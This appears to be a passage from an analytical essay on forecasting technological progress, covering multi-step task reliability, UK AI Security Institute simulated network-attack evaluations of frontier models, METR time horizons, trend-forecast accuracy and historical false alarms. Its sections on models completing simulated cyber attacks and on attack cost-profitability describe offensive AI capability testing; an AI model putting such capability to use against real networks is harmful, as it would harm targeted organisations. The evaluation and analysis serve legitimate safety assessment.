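| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent makes the whole task about 21 times as likely to succeed. At 80 per cent reliability, the task succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, so counting only finished tasks would miss most of the earlier progress. Measuring the reliability of each step would show steady improvement and make it possible to calculate when it would start to matter. The failure rate per step has to fall to about 2 per cent for an even chance of finishing 32 steps, and to about 1 per cent for 64.

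The formula assumes that the steps are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently, and that the system cannot recover from a mistake. Allowing recovery changes the result most. If the system can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, a 90 per cent success rate per step becomes 99 per cent. The chance of finishing all the steps rises from 3.4 to 72 per cent, although the system is no better at any step on the first try.

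If the steps are not independent, the threshold may disappear. In the extreme case, a single cause, such as whether the system has understood the goal, determines whether all 32 steps succeed or all fail. If each step is 90 per cent reliable, the whole task then also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and further improvements in reliability have a gradual effect.

Average reliability can hide a bottleneck when some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps of a task always succeed and the last succeeds one time in ten, the average is 97 per cent. Treating all 32 steps as equally reliable would give a 40 per cent chance of finishing, but the true chance is 10 per cent. If the system then learned to do the last step, its performance would improve abruptly, which would have been hard to predict from the average.

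The same arithmetic explains part of a dispute about "emergent abilities" in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described tasks, including some arithmetic, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets credit only when every digit is right, a smooth rise in its accuracy on single digits looks like a jump. With partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

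That explanation is sound for many tasks, but probably not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right choice for predicting effects, because a bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless to the recipient.

### The British network test

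Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish the test. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

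| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |

Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos, the average number of steps completed rose by six, while the share of attempts completed in full rose from none to three in ten. In three of ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

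The simple chain gives roughly similar numbers. An average of 16 steps would correspond to about 95 per cent reliability per step and a 21 per cent chance of finishing, and an average of 22 steps to nearly 98 per cent reliability and a 46 per cent chance. Both models finished less often than the chain predicts, perhaps because the later steps were harder, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. The models could also recover from some mistakes, which the chain does not allow. The institute cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, as its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes.

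Mythos's results on short tasks fit the same pattern. According to UC Today, it completed more than 85 per cent of the institute's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as several rivals, and outperformed them mainly on long sequences. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because easy tasks don't reveal differences between models that all do well on them. On expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

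The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### Thresholds set by cost and by defences

A capability can exist for years before it is practical enough to change what people do. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says he had not relied on Anthropic's coding assistant because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly save time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the result was usually right, and he began using it for his daily work. The model still made mistakes, but correcting them took less time than the model saved. This is one person's experience, and a year later he could not decide whether the newest Claude model was another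 turning point or "just another incremental improvement", even though he was using it constantly.

A small gain in reliability could also make a crime profitable. A full-length run of the 32-step test cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute. Suppose a criminal could earn $1,000 from each success. At 90 per cent reliability per step, an attempt would bring in $34 on average, less than the cost of the run. At 95 per cent, it would bring in $194. A fall in price could have the same effect without any gain in capability. The institute put the cost of a run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, though neither got as far in the test as Opus 4.6.

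Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, expects this kind of threshold to matter most for small organisations in sectors such as water, health care and local government. Skilled attackers may have left these organisations alone because attacking them was not worth the effort. Automation could make them worthwhile targets even if it never matches the skill of the best human attackers.

Defences set another threshold, which can move. If attackers improve steadily while defenders do nothing, attacks will start to succeed once the attackers' tools are good enough. If defenders improve at the same rate, attackers may never reach that point. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and respond faster. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have comparable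 tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or the use of insiders.

Defenders also get some warning because the most capable models are usually closed, meaning that their developers control access to them, and downloadable models take months to catch up. In July 2026 the institute estimated that the leading downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it.

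### Was Claude Mythos Preview an increment or a threshold?

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic claimed "a leap in these cyber skills", according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Others denied that Mythos was far off the trend, but some were comparing it with different models or measuring a different skill.

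The writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other models on an index of general capability that combines many AI tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Mythos to be above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for all companies. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos had moved narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos should be compared with earlier Claude models, which share its weaknesses on the index, and that it does break their trend.

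In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Mythos was not an important step towards general intelligence. He objects that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete requires success only half the time and covers only software, and he cites Naam's result as evidence that progress on a broader measure was close to trend. But he accepts that Mythos is very good at coding compared with its predecessors, so his argument does not contradict Anthropic's narrower claim about cyber skills. Success half the time may also be enough for an attacker who can try again, even though it is a low bar for an employer who needs dependable work.

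Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new ones less clear. Organisations with access to Mythos reported many more flaws than before, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were looking at results from an early, weaker version of Mythos.

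Meserole disagrees with Epoch AI more directly. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and he told a committee of the US Congress in June that the new cyber capabilities were not "an unexpected jump". His main numerical evidence came from a software engineering test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at that time, and Mythos later scored 93. But the test does not measure attacks, and because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, there was little room for a jump to appear. He also listed flaws that AI systems had found since 2024, which shows progress but not its speed.

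Epoch AI's index is therefore better evidence on whether Mythos was ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Meserole has a stronger case that policymakers should not have been surprised, and he too considers the threat real.

A lead of seven months is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts, which counted only jumps of at least ten years. It matters much more to defenders who have 4 to 7 months before similar capabilities can be downloaded. Mythos could therefore be a modest advance in capability and still cross a threshold in effect. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks Mythos was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its cyber capabilities had crossed a threshold that made Glasswing necessary. He does, however, regard the renewed ability to train larger models as a break in itself.

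### A harder network

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute said it was unclear whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its next major result favours the faster trend. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved a new simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the simulation took five months to build, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

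Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not cut short, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A small gain in reliability would not easily explain a change from no successes to nothing but successes. In a long chain of equal, independent steps, raising the chance of finishing from 10 to 90 per cent requires cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of about 22. A better explanation may be that the newer models recover from mistakes or have a skill the older one lacked. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute noted that both Astra models carried out "original and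 experimental security research" by themselves, which it had not seen before. Capability may have jumped as well as effect, but a single pass-or-fail test cannot show whether it did.

A faulty setting in the test also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. They faced no security team, and the institute had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect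 old systems they cannot repair or monitor.

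## How well past progress predicts future capability

Britain's AI Security Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network simulation, but two did. One missed forecast proves little, but judging a technology by how it is progressing requires such forecasts. Mosca's inequality, for example, requires an estimate of when a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption will arrive. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such forecasts, mostly using records of product costs.

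### What a trend forecast assumes

The simplest trend forecast extends a past rate of improvement. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double at regular intervals. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, so the cost after *t* years is *p*₀*e*^(μ*t*), where *p*₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling.

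A forecast based on past progress depends on three assumptions. The first is that the measure of progress keeps its meaning. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product from one decade to the next, but television sets change, so a record of their prices misses most of the improvement.

Extrapolating from past progress assumes that whatever caused the progress will continue. Nordmann pointed out that chip makers used Moore's law as a roadmap, which made it partly self-fulfilling. He objected to treating it as a law of history and applying it to fields where nobody was following such a roadmap.

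Finally, extrapolating from past progress assumes that no limit is near. Marcus calls ignoring limits the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby who doubles in weight in four months and is expected to keep doubling until college. He argues that shortages of energy or chips could slow AI, and that methods that work in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may not work elsewhere.

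### Tests on dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They then used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

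In a test of six rules for forecasting technology costs, Wright's law performed best. Proposed in 1936, it ties cost to the total number of units ever produced. Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time, came close behind, because production usually grows exponentially too and the two rules then give nearly the same forecast. A rule that combined them fitted past data well but forecast badly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's and Moore's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

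Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the expected error grew from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks last. A forecaster who looks τ years ahead on the basis of *m* past yearly changes should expect a squared error of

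(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*),

measured in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that pile up, and τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the underlying rate. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation:

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
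| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

A short record roughly doubles the error of a ten-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, using more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. They found that it described the errors well, particularly once they accounted for the tendency of good years to follow good years.

They also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more, but it can still be easier to predict when a technology will reach a given level if it improves quickly and steadily. Transistor costs fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a yearly fluctuation of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. For a ten-year forecast based on 30 past changes, the typical error equals about two years of progress. Aluminium costs fluctuated much less, by 0.08, but fell by only about 2 per cent a year, so the corresponding error equals about fifteen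 years of progress.

These tests probably make trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting at the start of those records would not have known which technologies to drop. The tests also cover changes in the cost of making the same product, so they offer no direct evidence about when a technology will do something new.

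### A solar forecast worked through

Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If that rate continued for 17 years, the price in 2030 would be 0.82 × *e*^(−0.10 × 17), or about 15 cents.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price of 82 cents, which is about 5.5 times their central forecast. Because their errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there should also be a 5 per cent chance that the price is below the forecast by a factor of more than 5.5, which means under 3 cents. The 90 per cent range therefore runs from about 3 to 82 cents.

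By 2024, solar modules were selling on the world market for roughly 10 to 15 cents a watt. The price had reached the central forecast for 2030 about six years early, but was still well within the forecast range. A manufacturer of a competing technology would have been unprepared if it had expected that price only in 2030 and had not planned for the full range.

### From two bits a minute to speech

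Nordmann's example of a bad extrapolation was about devices that let paralysed people communicate through brain signals. The draft minutes of a workshop recorded that such devices managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, by the time of the workshop. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

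The arithmetic doesn't support that date. People speak about 160 words a minute, or 7,000 to 8,000 bits at the workshop's eight bits per letter. If speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, the devices would have matched speech in about 2013 and passed a million bits a minute by 2020. If it had instead risen by the same amount each year, they would have reached about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or roughly four words. Two observations are too few to tell which curve is right. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives no error estimate with fewer than four yearly changes.

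In 2020, nobody was communicating through a brain implant at the speed of speech. Chethan Pandarinath and colleagues reported in 2017 that a paralysed volunteer typed about eight words a minute by steering a cursor. In 2020, Joseph Makin and colleagues decoded speech with word error rates as low as 3 per cent, but their volunteers could still talk and were reading aloud from small sets of sentences.

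Progress then sped up. David Moses and colleagues (2021) decoded the attempted speech of a man who could not speak intelligibly. Teams led by Francis Willett and Sean Metzger published much faster systems in 2023. Nicholas Card and colleagues reduced errors in 2024, and their 2025 preprint described nearly two years of home use by the man in their 2024 study.

| Reported | What the device decoded | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
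|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandarinath, 2017 | Cursor movements | Any | 8 | – |
| Moses, 2021 | Attempted speech | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Willett, 2023 | Attempted speech | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger, 2023 | Attempted speech | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card, 2024 | Attempted speech | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card, 2025 | Attempted speech | 125,000 | 56 | Under 1% in prompted tests |

Each row describes a single volunteer, so the table shows what these systems can do but not whether they are ready for deployment. Still, they reached between a fifth and a half of natural speed with a usable vocabulary, and errors fell from one word in four to fewer than one in a hundred.

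The workshop predicted the direction of progress correctly but got the date wrong. Nordmann was right that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to fluent speech, but a sceptic can be right about why one method will fail and still overlook another. The large gains came from a change of method, in which electrodes recorded brain activity as people tried to move their lips, tongue and larynx, and language models helped turn the signals into words. Nordmann's deeper reason for doubt was that scientists had not shown that thoughts can be found in the brain at all. That turned out not to matter, because engineers could decode intended movements without settling what a thought is.

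### Driverless cars

Forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive were much too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for commercial ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

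These were partly promises to investors, but a measured trend also supported the optimism. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often a human driver took over. Google's cars went about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015 and about 5,100 in 2016. At that rate of growth, they would have gone more than 300,000 miles between takeovers by 2019. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, reported about 13,200 for that year.

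The measure was poor because companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and the same car does better when tested on easy streets than on hard ones. Engineers also tend to fix common problems first, which leaves the rare and strange situations for last.

Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo's driverless service works within its prepared areas, so people who said in 2019 that the technology would never work were also wrong. But there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere.

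### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI is in the time horizon, a measure devised by METR. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may finish them much sooner.

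Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a LessWrong post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which works out at about seventeenfold a year. Both growth rates draw on much the same measurements, so the rate depends on how someone fits the line.

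According to the LessWrong post, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The post attributes the recent pace largely to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their total spending, but not once it had become a large part. Because this forecast is based on the cause of the trend, it gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown, which the curve alone would not.

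METR's tasks also limit how long a horizon it can measure, because it needs tasks that the model usually fails. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level by May. The apparent speed-up in early 2026 could therefore be partly an artefact of having too few hard tasks.

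Marcus replied to the excitement over Mythos that the test had run out of tasks only at the 50 per cent success threshold. The threshold greatly affects the measured horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If METR's curve held at higher success rates, the same model would reach 95 per cent only on tasks of about two minutes, and 99 per cent on tasks of a few seconds. Nobody has measured horizons at those rates, which is part of Marcus's complaint.

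Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 mainly delays when models reach a given task length, however, because the two horizons have grown at similar rates. Opus 4.5's horizon at 50 per cent is almost eleven times its horizon at 80 per cent. If horizons grew tenfold a year, models would reach any given length at 80 per cent success about a year after reaching it at 50 per cent; if they grew threefold, the delay would be about two years.

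### Test tasks and work inside companies

The objection that the tasks are unlike real work is harder to answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Lee adds that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

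In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The first was the time horizon that forecasters had inferred from Epoch AI's general capability index, which is not METR's own measurement. The second was the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September, the inferred horizon of the best model was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compared similar models, the inferred horizon was still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

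OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives monthly success rates for research tasks that the company's staff handed to AI agents, with one rate for each of two ranges of task length. Placing each rate at the middle of its range and fitting a METR-style curve through each month's two points gives rough horizons to compare with Naam's.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
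| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 and barely changed in seven months, which supports his claim that dependable performance is improving slowly. At 50 per cent success, the horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months. This growth is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend before 2024. Naam has therefore found good evidence that forecasters overestimated the level of practical ability. Whether they also overestimated its growth depends on the success rate required.

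Two points on a curve are weak evidence, and the 80 per cent figures lie outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported. The company also cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The figures will understate progress if staff delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff learn to pick tasks that suit the agents. Success also varied by kind of task, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

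Impossible tasks are another difficulty, which Naam discusses in a reply to his critics. If one delegated task in ten is so badly specified that nobody could complete it, an agent must succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

### How experts have erred

Expert judgment is an alternative to extrapolating trends, but experts have made large errors in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models underestimated how fast costs would fall.

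Recent expert forecasts of AI benchmark performance have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the strong forecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

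People who measure AI progress have also underestimated it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member wrote that forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January already looked much too conservative a month later. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected the increase, and noted that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

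METR's finding matters because forecasts based on past progress assume that the cause of the trend will continue. If AI now contributes to its own improvement, a forecast based on the years before 2025 may underestimate future progress. But the estimate is based on an index of easily checked tasks, which METR concedes could exaggerate the gain, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

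Experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise, and forecasters who inferred working ability from test scores overestimated what the models could do in an office. The same person could make both mistakes, so the Forecasting Research Institute and Naam do not contradict each other.

### A range of dates

Suppose an official wants to know when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, half the time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the two rates of growth on LessWrong give these dates:

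| Horizon in February 2026 | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | Summer 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | Summer 2027 | Spring 2029 |

The range covers nearly three years, even though METR's measure is one of the better ones available. Requiring 80 per cent success would move the range to roughly mid-2027 to mid-2031. The dates in the corners of the table are less likely than those in the middle, and if the cause of progress changes, the true date could fall outside the table. The range is still narrow enough to plan with. An official whose protective measure takes four years to build is probably already late, while one who needs six months could reasonably wait for better measurements.

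All of these dates refer to performance on tests like METR's. They do not show when an AI system will do a month of unsupervised work in a real company, which could be much later, judging by Naam's evidence. They are an even weaker guide to when anyone will be hurt, because that also depends on access, cost and defences. Shor's algorithm links a quantum computer of a given size to a particular harm, but nobody has found a comparable rule for converting a one-month time horizon into a number of successful attacks.

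## The costs of early alarms and of late ones

When forecasts give a range of several years, some people who rely on them will act too soon and others too late. An *early alarm* is concern people act on before a capability exists, and a *late alarm* is concern they act on only after harm has begun. An early alarm is a *false alarm* if the harm would not have come even without action. False alarms are hard to identify because a danger people averted and one that was never real can look the same afterwards.

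### Three alarms

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues published a way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some biologists feared that gut bacteria carrying toxin genes or tumour-virus genes might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, made these precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. It began relaxing the rules within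 a few years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

Nobody is known to have fallen ill from an organism made this way. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The alarm was probably false for most experiments but not for a few, and the NIH still require special approval for work with genes for the deadliest toxins. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strict rules that followed caused further delay. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British centre for research on germ warfare, to find a secure enough laboratory.

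The alarm about the ozone layer began in June 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions release it again each time. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required CFC use to fall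 by half and later almost to zero.

CFCs are a mixed case, because the spray-can ban came before any harm was visible and the treaty came after. In 1974 CFCs were already in everyday use, but the harm had not yet appeared. No one predicted the hole over Antarctica. The models showed a slow, modest loss of ozone because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world without controls and found that two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065. The delay also did lasting harm, since the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

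The third alarm was about machines that nobody has built. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) recounts a 1959 talk, often seen as the origin of nanotechnology, in which the physicist Richard Feynman said he saw nothing in physics to rule out moving things atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves from common materials might multiply until they had consumed the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, urged scientists to give up the research. Four years later Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. That same year Drexler himself argued, with Chris Phoenix, that factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the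 wild.

No government restricted self-copying machines, so the alarm did little harm beyond taking up people's attention. It looks false after forty years without such machines, but nobody has proved that they are impossible, so the alarm could still turn out to have been very early.

### How common are false alarms?

Opponents of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. To test this, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

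| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms have little in common:

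- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that the mechanism does not operate in people.
- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest again. The fungus returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.
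- From the late 1960s American regulators stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. Reviews since the early 1980s have found irradiated food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their review is good evidence that people who complain about false alarms often pick bad examples. For example, one of the 28 real risks in the review is the loss of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book treated as a false alarm.

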